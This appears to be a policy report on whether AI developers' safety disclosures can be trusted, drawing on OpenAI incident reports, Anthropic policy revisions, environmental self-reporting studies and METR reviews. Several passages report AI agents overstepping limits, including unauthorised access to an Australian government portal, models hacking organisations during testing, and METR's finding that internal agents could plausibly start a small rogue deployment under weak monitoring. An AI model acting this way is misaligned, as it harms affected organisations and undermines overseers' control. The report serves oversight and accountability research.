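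*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes how OpenAI decides which incidents to disclose. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams assess it. Anyone who favours disclosure but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Legal and security obligations can delay publication, though the company may issue an early notice.

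OpenAI's framework sets no fixed timetable for the most complex cases, generally those that involve outside organisations, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have been one of these cases. So the deadlines apply to the milder cases, and the company can take as long as it needs to report the ones outsiders would most urgently want to hear about.

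OpenAI was frank about other limits. It said that the six reports were a first set rather than a full account, did not show the full range or severity of incidents, and should not be used to estimate how often models misbehave. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

OpenAI said it had observed the six cases in the last six months, but the earliest dates from October 2025, eleven months before publication. Both can be true if staff noticed the October case only later. If so, the targets in business days would have done little for readers, because they don't limit how long a case can go unnoticed.

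In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a government health statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI identified the breach in August, during a review that followed the Hugging Face incident, and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. OpenAI therefore told the government about three months after the breach, and between ten days and six weeks after identifying it.

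Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, accepted that the company should have been much faster, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. In October he promised that OpenAI would alert affected bodies in Singapore immediately once it was confident an incident had occurred. He wouldn't commit to a number of days, and said that governments should set the deadline. Only OpenAI can judge when it is confident, so its promise to alert them immediately is weaker than it seems.

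The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also took months to report similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026). OpenAI's record looks the worst partly because journalists and outside researchers have examined it most closely.

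### Changing a promise in the open

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out the safeguards the company wants in place before it trains or releases more capable models. The original version committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 the company dropped that unilateral commitment, arguing that stopping alone would do little good if less careful developers carried on. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised regular public reports on risk and has begun to publish them.

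Anthropic announced the change, explained it and kept the older versions available, so critics could see exactly what it had given up. It has also reported small lapses that outsiders wouldn't have noticed. In October 2024, for example, it admitted finishing one set of tests three days later than its policy required.

Openness doesn't make a promise more binding, though. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard its policy required for a more dangerous class of model, so that it no longer covered theft by the most sophisticated insiders. It recorded the change in the policy's list of revisions. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. If a developer can rewrite a rule shortly before having to follow it, readers can learn the developer's current intentions from the rule, but not much about its future conduct.

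OpenAI handled a similar change less openly. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent policy, and published a list of the main changes. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that the list left one out. OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (those given extra training for a particular purpose) unless it planned to release their weights. Anyone could have found this by comparing the two versions line by line, but few readers do that.

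### How common each failure is

The table sorts the record by type of failure. The counts cover only the cases described here and come from different groups of companies, so they can't be added together or used to calculate a rate for the industry.

| Failure | Cases | How common in this evidence | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | None proved; several disputed | Rare or well hidden | Leaked documents and anonymous staff |
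| Broken promise | The 20 per cent pledge; late or missing Seoul frameworks | Frequent where a promise has a date: 8 of 20 Seoul signatories missed theirs | Insiders for compute; the calendar for frameworks |
| Omission | The wiki; late safety reports; undisclosed training data | The most common by far: the average developer scores 40 out of 100 for transparency | Journalists, outside researchers and scorecards |
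| Silent revision | OpenAI's 2025 framework; arguably Kwon's account of the 20 per cent | A few known cases | Former staff and comparison of old and new wording |

The closest thing to a proven false statement is Altman's claim that he hadn't known about a provision in OpenAI's exit agreements, under which departing staff stood to lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. He wrote this in May 2024, when the agreements became public. Vox then reported on company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI sweeping power to take shares back, though a signature doesn't prove that he had read or remembered the clause. Altman also said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and no case has emerged to contradict him.

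Whether Kwon's assurance about the 20 per cent is true depends on what counts as safety work, and the denial about the lawyers left out the executives. Both disputed statements fit the prediction that people who dislike lying will still choose a convenient definition or keep quiet. The absence of proven lies is weak evidence of honesty, because in most of these cases nobody independent has seen the records that would settle the matter.

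The promises developers have kept tend to be specific, fairly cheap and easy for outsiders to see. Twelve companies published frameworks at around the agreed time. OpenAI produced its reporting rules eleven days after acknowledging the wiki incident. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it would bring in outside evaluators, and METR published its assessment in October. OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge was neither cheap nor easy for outsiders to see, and the people best placed to report on it had signed, or expected to be asked to sign, agreements not to criticise the company.

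## Does unchecked disclosure change conduct or win trust in other industries?

It is hard to say what AI developers would have done if they had promised and published nothing, so polluting industries offer better evidence on whether disclosure changes conduct. Companies in these industries have reported their own pollution for decades, often while similar companies did not, and researchers can sometimes compare the reports with separate measurements.

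### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, the US Congress required manufacturing plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals every year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in a database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Plants above a certain size must file, but each works out its own figures, often by estimate.

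Reported releases fell by about 43 per cent in the first eleven years, by the EPA's count. That doesn't prove disclosure caused the fall, because no earlier record exists for comparison, other environmental rules applied at the same time, and plants can lower their figures by changing how they estimate them.

*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) tested whether the first Toxics Release Inventory figures, published in June 1989, were news to journalists and investors. Journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures. The reporting companies' shares also lost an average of about $4 million in value per company that day, relative to what the market's movements would have predicted. Konar and Cohen later found that the companies whose shares fell furthest went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Some of those cuts would probably have happened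 anyway, because the dirtiest companies tend to have the cheapest cuts left to make. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) found that investors' reactions varied across three highly polluting industries.

Bui, in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, observed that the evidence for the Inventory came mainly from share prices, and used plant-level data on oil refineries to test whether disclosure had caused the cuts in toxic releases. Refineries must also meet ordinary pollution limits, and the equipment they install to do so may reduce toxic releases too.

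Investors may also care less about pollution than about the legal costs it brings. The asset manager Mirova summarises work by Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly on 478 environmental violations between 1980 and 2000. The first press report of an allegation cut a company's share value by 1.69 per cent on average. In cases with penalty data, legal costs (fines, damages and clean-up) averaged 2.26 per cent of the company's market value, while the average share loss was 0.62 per cent. If customers and investors had punished the companies beyond the legal penalties, the share loss should have been larger than the legal costs. A developer that declares a small safety budget breaks no law, so these results give little reason to expect its shares to fall.

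Local publicity is another possible source of pressure. *Press and Leaks* (Campa, 2012) combined data on 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009 with the location and content of newspapers. Plants with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their toxic emissions. In Campa's model, the threat of a story can be enough to make companies that fear losing customers adjust their emissions. Places with many newspapers probably differ in other ways, such as wealth, which makes the effect of the press hard to isolate.

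### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, is closer to what AI developers do now, because the industry wrote the rules and ran the scheme. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, launched it in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Companies accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required a company to keep reducing its waste, for example, but let it decide by how much. Each year the company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment and sent it to the association. No outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

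King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using 1987–1996 Inventory data on 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant on how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. A plant that released 70 units when similar plants released 50 would get a poor score, even if a much larger plant released 500.

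The chemical companies that joined Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme, were already dirtier than their peers. Members then improved no faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in the simpler models, but this gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. The safest conclusion is that membership didn't help, rather than that it did harm.

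The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and the cuts came faster after 1990 than before. A member could have truthfully advertised this, but members had only kept up their earlier pace. The acceleration came from companies outside the programme.

King and Lenox suggest that a shared code can work as a smoke screen. Without one, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. If all of them sign the same code, a careless company looks like a careful one and can point to its membership after an accident. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) describes the underlying problems as adverse selection (poor performers join to hide among better ones), moral hazard (members make less effort once they have joined) and free riding (others enjoy the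 industry's improved reputation without contributing).

The study has weaknesses. Companies chose whether to join. The models explain only a small part of the variation in improvement, partly because plants tend to cut emissions in jumps when they install new equipment. Members may also have reported more carefully than others in 1990. In that case they were cleaner than they looked, and their slower progress might just mean they had fewer easy cuts left.

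The industry later tightened the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to Lenox's follow-up research by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new compulsory security programme included outside verification. The trade journalist Basta later described compliance and auditing as mandatory features of the programme. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King, citing a federal report, gives his and Lenox's research some of the credit for the changes. These accounts show that the rules became stricter, but not whether certification reduced pollution, because they don't compare members' emissions with other companies' after the change.

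### Reported reductions and rising emissions

The US government tried a voluntary register of greenhouse gases. According to the Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006), 417 organisations took part between 1995 and the 2004 reporting year, including power companies, manufacturers, coal mines and landfills. They could report emissions, reductions, or both.

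Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared the emissions reductions that participants in the register reported with their actual emissions. As a group, participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas companies that stayed out of the register reduced their emissions.

Participants could truthfully report reductions while their total emissions rose. Suppose a power company's emissions rise from 100 units to 108 because it sells more electricity, but would have risen to 111 if it hadn't repaired a boiler that year. It can correctly report a reduction of 3. Similarly, an AI developer could list ten new safety projects in a year when its capabilities research doubled.

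Participants tended to be large companies under strong regulatory pressure, so they may have differed from non-participants in ways unrelated to the register. Participation also made no significant difference to carbon intensity, a fairer test because it measures emissions relative to output and so allows for growth.

In 2002 the president ordered changes to make the reports more accurate and easier to verify, and the 2006 guidelines were part of the result. In 2010 the EPA set up a separate programme that required large emitters, including many power plants, to report.

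### Companies that report their own violations

Self-reporting has a better record when companies report bad news to someone who can punish them. Under its Audit Policy, the EPA reduces penalties for companies that find their own violations, disclose and correct them, and agree to keep checking. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that did this later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected them less.

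In the 2008 version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short matched facilities subject to the Clean Air Act that had reported violations with others that looked similar beforehand, then compared how the two groups changed. Suppose accidental releases fell from ten a year to seven at the reporting facilities and from ten to nine at the matched ones. The estimated effect would be two fewer releases a year, since one of the three would probably have disappeared anyway.

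Toffel and Short measured performance mainly by the number of releases from abnormal events, such as ruptured tanks. This was a sensible choice because inspectors who visit a plant less often will also find fewer violations. On average, abnormal releases fell at facilities that had reported themselves, but the evidence for this was strong only among facilities with clean records, and there was none among those with a history of problems. Self-policing seems to have improved fairly good companies without reforming bad ones.

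The study's main weakness is that the plants volunteered. Matching can account for a plant's past inspections and violations, but not for a new manager who decides both to report old violations and to fix the tanks. The data on abnormal releases also came from the plants' own filings to the Inventory.

The better result may be partly because companies have something to lose by reporting. Toffel and Short argue that most voluntary programmes are so easy to join that joining reveals nothing about a company, whereas admitting a violation has real consequences. They also cite an analysis of many voluntary environmental programmes, which concluded that participants had not improved more than other companies, though some programmes that required monitoring and certification had done better. OpenAI's reports of misbehaving models contain bad news, so they are more like the Audit Policy disclosures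 than a safety budget is. But OpenAI publishes them under its own rules and decides which cases qualify.

### When the polluter pays the auditor

Requiring an audit doesn't guarantee that the report is true. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state regulator, covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

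Under the normal system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. On paper, the state had safeguards. It certified audit teams, could strike off those that filed false reports, and limited how many years in a row a firm could audit the same plant. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

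The researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. For particulates, the fine matter that comes out of boiler chimneys, the auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the engineers' readings were above it. So at most 41 of every 100 plants complied while auditors passed 93, which means at least 52 of those passes were wrong. Some mismatches could be innocent, because pollution varies from day to day. However, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers', and chance wouldn't produce a cluster like that.

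For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed the arrangement:

- They assigned the auditor at random, so a plant couldn't shop for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers re-checked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

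Auditors working under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they too reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

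Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed. They think the changes depended on one another, since higher pay without re-checks, for example, would have left room for side payments. Roughly three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, though the rate was similar in both groups. The setting also matters. The regulator had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study, so an honest report could have serious consequences.

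Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in many other markets, including financial accounting and environmental certification, also depend on the companies they audit. The Illinois law on frontier AI forbids developers to tie an auditor's payment to the findings, but the auditor still has an incentive to win the next year's contract. That incentive was much of the problem in Gujarat.

### Who believes the disclosures

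Most of these researchers measured pollution rather than trust, but their work gives some idea of how different audiences reacted.

The public was already hostile when the chemical industry began its programme. Industry polls cited by King and Lenox show favourable opinion falling from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40 to 58. People did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. In those conditions a careful company gains little from its own disclosures, because its reputation depends on the worst company in the industry. Nash notes that trade associations have adopted such codes only in industries that people regard as unsafe or untrustworthy. A survey might therefore find less trust in industries that disclose more, even if disclosure had no effect on trust.

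Specialists judged such disclosures more critically. Kim and Lyon found that companies under pressure from environmental groups were less likely to join the greenhouse gas register, which suggests that the groups saw it as greenwash. In Gujarat, the regulator considered the audits so unreliable that its staff reviewed them mostly as a formality.

American regulators disagreed about whether to trust companies that reported their own violations. One EPA inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of such a company. Another said he would be more suspicious, because a plant that had made one mistake was probably making others. In practice, regulators significantly reduced their inspections only at facilities with clean records. They seem to have put more weight on a facility's history than on its disclosure.

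Evidence on AI developers is thin. A Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025 found that about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, but it did not test whether disclosure would raise trust. None of the environmental studies tested whether ordinary people believe a checked claim more than an unchecked one. The laboratory experiments by Jin and colleagues are relevant but inconclusive, since they tested how people react when information is not disclosed.

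A simple, direct test would be to show three groups of people the same statement, that ten per cent of a developer's research compute goes to safety. Researchers would tell one group that nobody had checked it, another that an auditor hired by the developer had, and the third that an auditor chosen by a regulator had. If all three groups trusted the developer equally, it would have no public relations reason to pay for a real check. If people trusted the two audited versions equally, and more than the unchecked one, the developer would do best to hire its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did.

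### What the successful programmes had in common

According to King, effective self-regulation needs, among other things, impartial evaluation and pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. The results above fit this fairly well, and suggest three conditions in particular: numbers that outsiders can compare, an audience able to act on them, and a regulator that could step in.

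| Programme | Comparable numbers | Audience able to act | Regulator in the background | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Yes, pounds of each chemical at each plant | Journalists, investors, neighbours | Yes, filing is compulsory | Reported releases fell; disclosure's share of the credit is uncertain |
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | No, companies set their own targets | Weak, since members looked alike | Not for the codes | Members improved no faster than others |
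| Voluntary greenhouse gas register | No, companies chose what to report | Weak, and campaigners seem to have distrusted it | Not for the reports | No significant effect on carbon intensity |
| EPA Audit Policy | Partly, specific violations | EPA and state inspectors | Yes | Fewer accidental releases, at facilities with clean records |
| Gujarat, plant pays the auditor | Only on paper | The regulator, which had stopped relying on the reports | Yes | Many false reports |
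| Gujarat, reformed audits | Yes, with re-checks | The regulator | Yes | Fewer false reports, less pollution |

Six cases from one field are too few to prove that these conditions matter, especially since the conditions were identified after looking at the results. Two of the cases also involve the same regulator, once with reliable numbers and once without. But that pair is the strongest evidence here, because plants were assigned to the two systems at random.

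AI developers mostly don't meet the condition that disclosed numbers be comparable. Each developer can define safety research for itself, whereas a pound of benzene is the same at every plant. Only Anthropic has published a clearly defined safety share so far, so readers have nothing to compare it with. Counts of staff who leave safety teams would be much easier to standardise.

Frontier AI developers partly meet the condition of having an audience that can act on what they disclose. Journalists follow the companies closely, business customers can change supplier, and skilled staff can work elsewhere. Anthropic now has public shareholders as well. But investors might prefer a developer that spends less on safety, and a research programme has no nearby residents to respond to its disclosures, as a chemical plant does.

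A regulator can act on false statements about catastrophic risk, but not on how much safety work developers do, because no law sets a minimum for staff or compute.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with a more successful scheme, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators police one another. The institute has twice given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. AI developers are also few enough to watch one another closely, but they compete fiercely, whereas regulation limited competition between nuclear operators. An industry body for AI could also report a member that neglected safety research to a regulator, but the regulator would have no standard on staff or compute to enforce.

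## What makes a declaration checkable without full verification?

Researchers in Gujarat caught false pollution audits by sending engineers to remeasure the same chimneys. Nobody can routinely do that to an AI developer, because the evidence sits on its own computers. But a false declaration can still come to light if an employee talks, a court obtains documents, or the declaration conflicts with something the developer can't hide, such as the power its data centres draw. Outside reviewers may also see part of the evidence, on terms the developer has accepted. These checks all work much better when the declaration is specific.

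### What North Korea declared in 1992

In May 1992 North Korea gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, its first account of its nuclear material. It reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors then took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. Plutonium-241 slowly decays into americium, and chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows how long ago the separation happened. About 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 decays in one year and about 14 per cent in three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all the samples should have been the same age. Instead, their ages corresponded to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also didn't match the plutonium North Korea had declared.

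In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites that it suspected of holding more waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans most countries from making nuclear weapons. In April the agency's board found the country in breach of its obligations and referred the matter to the UN Security Council.

North Korea declared how much plutonium it had separated and when, which allowed inspectors' samples to prove its account false and gave the IAEA specific grounds for demanding access. Without those quantities and dates, the samples would have shown only that it had separated plutonium several times. But inspectors could take samples only because North Korea had agreed to inspections, which the biological weapons treaty lacks. The IAEA also never established how much plutonium the country really had, and exposing the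 false declaration led to a crisis instead of a corrected declaration.

### Employees who know the records

An engineer who runs a developer's computing clusters might need only one spreadsheet to refute its claim that ten per cent of research compute goes to safety. Whether she would speak up depends partly on her legal protection. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish or silence employees for reporting a breach of the Act, or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

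However, these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so they would probably not cover the engineer. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities, but declaring a flattering compute share may not break any law. Neither law protects someone who takes the records to a journalist or an outside evaluator.

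Employees can also report suspected fraud on investors to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, and companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting it.

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in October 2026 shows how uncertain insiders' position is. The company suspected them of leaking details of its models' designs, and maintains that it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns.

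According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC report, Balesni and Korbak believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. The Associated Press reported in October that Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says OpenAI gave the three dismissed employees different, weak reasons in simultaneous meetings, which he takes as a sign that the reasons were pretexts.

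There could have been both a real leak and an unfair dismissal, but outsiders can't judge the case because OpenAI hasn't said exactly what the breach was. Whoever is right, the case affects other employees. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to him and to third parties. If employees don't know which conversations with evaluators could get them fired, they will probably tell evaluators less. A developer could reduce this fear by publishing its rules on what staff may tell evaluators and who decides borderline cases.

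Other insiders have spoken out after resigning. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and left at about the time of the dismissals. He said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough, and that the problem was their culture more than specific rules. Such testimony is useful evidence of a company's risk posture, especially from someone who wrote its public safety documents. But it can't confirm or refute a compute share, and people who resign in protest are not a random sample of the staff.

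Wiblin thinks public criticism by staff and journalists has achieved a lot for modest effort, partly because companies fear losing the people they need. If he is right, developers have something to lose from being caught in a falsehood even when they have broken no law, which adds to the penalty for lying in the earlier deterrence model.

### Liability for false statements

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. Only the state attorney general can enforce these rules, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so one maximum fine would equal about a quarter of an hour's revenue. The investigation and publicity would probably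 hurt the company more than the fine.

The Act also exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that calculated its share in a flattering way could therefore defend itself by saying it sincerely believed that mixed work counted as safety, a defence that wouldn't be open to a company that invented the figure. A developer can make a compute share easier to enforce by writing it into its safety framework, because a false claim to be following the framework would then break the Act.

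Investors have stronger remedies. Under American securities law, people who bought shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, the SEC filing that contains the prospectus, included a materially false statement or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For statements made elsewhere, such as in a blog post, they generally have to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly and that the falsehood caused their loss.

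A misstatement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Suppose a listed developer said in its prospectus that safety received 10 per cent of research compute when the true figure was 3 per cent. Investors might not care, or might be pleased to learn that more compute had gone into products. If the share price didn't fall when the truth emerged, they would have little or nothing to claim. A similar error in total research spending would be much easier to sue over, because investors use that figure to value the company.

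A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal records, which is probably the closest an outsider can get to verification without an audit. But in most federal securities class actions, the plaintiffs can't demand documents until a judge decides their complaint is specific enough to proceed. They often get the specifics from former employees, so protecting insiders matters for the courts as well.

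### Chips, power and invoices

Large computing clusters are hard to hide. Satellite photographs show buildings and cooling equipment, permits list generators, and electricity companies record large connections. Analysts can use these traces to estimate computing power. If a site draws 140 megawatts and each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, the site can run about 100,000 chips. The earlier example of a 90-day run used the same number of chips, so the same ceiling of roughly 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations applies. A developer that declared far more for the site would have made a false statement or used machines elsewhere.

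Financial accounts allow a similar check. If Anthropic paid an average of $2 per chip per hour, its $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 would pay for about a million chips running around the clock, which would draw about 1.4 gigawatts. An analyst could compare this with the capacity of the sites that Anthropic is known to use. The $2 is an assumption, and a price of $4 would halve both estimates.

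These estimates are rough because they depend on which chips are in the building, and newer chips do far more work per watt. Many developers also rent machines from cloud companies, whose other customers may use the same site. But chip suppliers and cloud companies keep their own invoices, which a developer can't rewrite and a court or regulator could request.

Physical traces are almost no help in checking what the compute was used for, because a data centre draws about the same power whether its chips are training a monitor to catch misbehaving agents or training the agents to write better code.

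The table applies these checks to four of the declarations discussed earlier. The judgements are inferences.

| Declaration | Who inside could contradict it | Would a false statement risk liability? | What outsiders might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ten per cent of our research compute goes to safety" | Engineers with access to job records | Doubtful, unless it is in the safety framework | Nothing about purpose |
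| Total research compute for the year | Finance and infrastructure staff | Probably, if the company sells shares to the public | Power, chip purchases and accounts |
| "Twelve of our 80 safety researchers left" | The people who left and their colleagues | Unlikely | Online career profiles |
| "None of our current training runs produces a model that reasons in a form people can't read" | Anyone who worked on such a run | Possibly, as a statement about managing catastrophic risk | Little, unless the company releases the model |

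### METR's questionnaire and the right to leave quietly

Outside reviewers can see things that leave no public trace. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They supplied non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report on all four.

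METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents did not have the means to make such a deployment highly robust against security measures. METR expected this to change within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

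The companies provided much of their information by answering a questionnaire. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes the process in *Total research transparency would be nice*. Each question needed an obvious link to the risk that AI systems pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Staff at the companies passed the answers to lawyers and communications teams, and METR received what Cotra calls "a Very Official Response". METR could ask about specific worries but couldn't make open requests such as "describe your training process in detail", so it had little chance of finding a problem it hadn't already thought of.

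One of the specific questions was whether the companies used model designs that reason in neuralese instead of English. All four said they did not. Their answer is a real example of the flat denial in the table, though it covers only early 2026.

The companies couldn't veto the public report, which METR counts as an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of their information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. This weakens the argument that silence is bad news, because readers can't be suspicious of a withdrawal they don't know about. A better rule would let a company leave at any time but allow the reviewer to publish the fact and date of its withdrawal.

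Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned missing material only where it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although comparison is one of the main things readers would want from a review of four companies.

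### When the private version is less reassuring

METR has also reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote about itself. In May 2026 it published a review of the part of the February report on AI automating research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from this source was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own conclusion partly on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

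Anthropic planned to correct the report, so METR published two reviews, one of the text it first received and one that anticipated the corrections. Readers can see from the first review what the company had written before anyone checked it. A miscounted answer is a small error, but outsiders could not have found it in the published summary.

On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings from Anthropic's August report. METR's best guess was that the risk had been low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the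 company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Two weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered another section of the August report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

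*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of this section described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. It judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

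The public wording may have been accurate, since 1.97 is below 2, but it still reassured readers more than the private evidence justified. METR could point this out because it had read both versions. Such comparisons are probably the most valuable thing an outside reviewer can offer, since developers seem to mislead more often by selecting what to disclose than by lying.

### A hundred pages, mostly redacted

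METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace of progress, published on the same day in November, drew on a much wider range of records. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's summary of what it saw. The data included benchmark scores, training compute in several areas, staff surveys, headcount and the attribution of progress to particular employees. METR also held about 15 interviews, within an agreed scope that left out especially sensitive topics. Anthropic refused a small number of requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so it depended on the company's measurements of them.

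METR's full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic made the redactions described earlier. Under the agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic's reason for the redaction was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, in the post reprinted by ETV Bharat, argued that this would worsen the risks that worried METR. The argument is reasonable for a training method, but the redaction also protects Anthropic's lead, so outsiders can't tell how much each motive shaped it. A government agency could read the full report and judge this without showing it to rivals. thezvi suggests that Congress should subpoena the report.

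Readers can examine the benchmark evidence, but it is weak on its own. METR's main estimate was that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. Brinsa notes that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR assumes task difficulty is distributed, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR had other reasons for settling on roughly double, but readers must largely take those on trust. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

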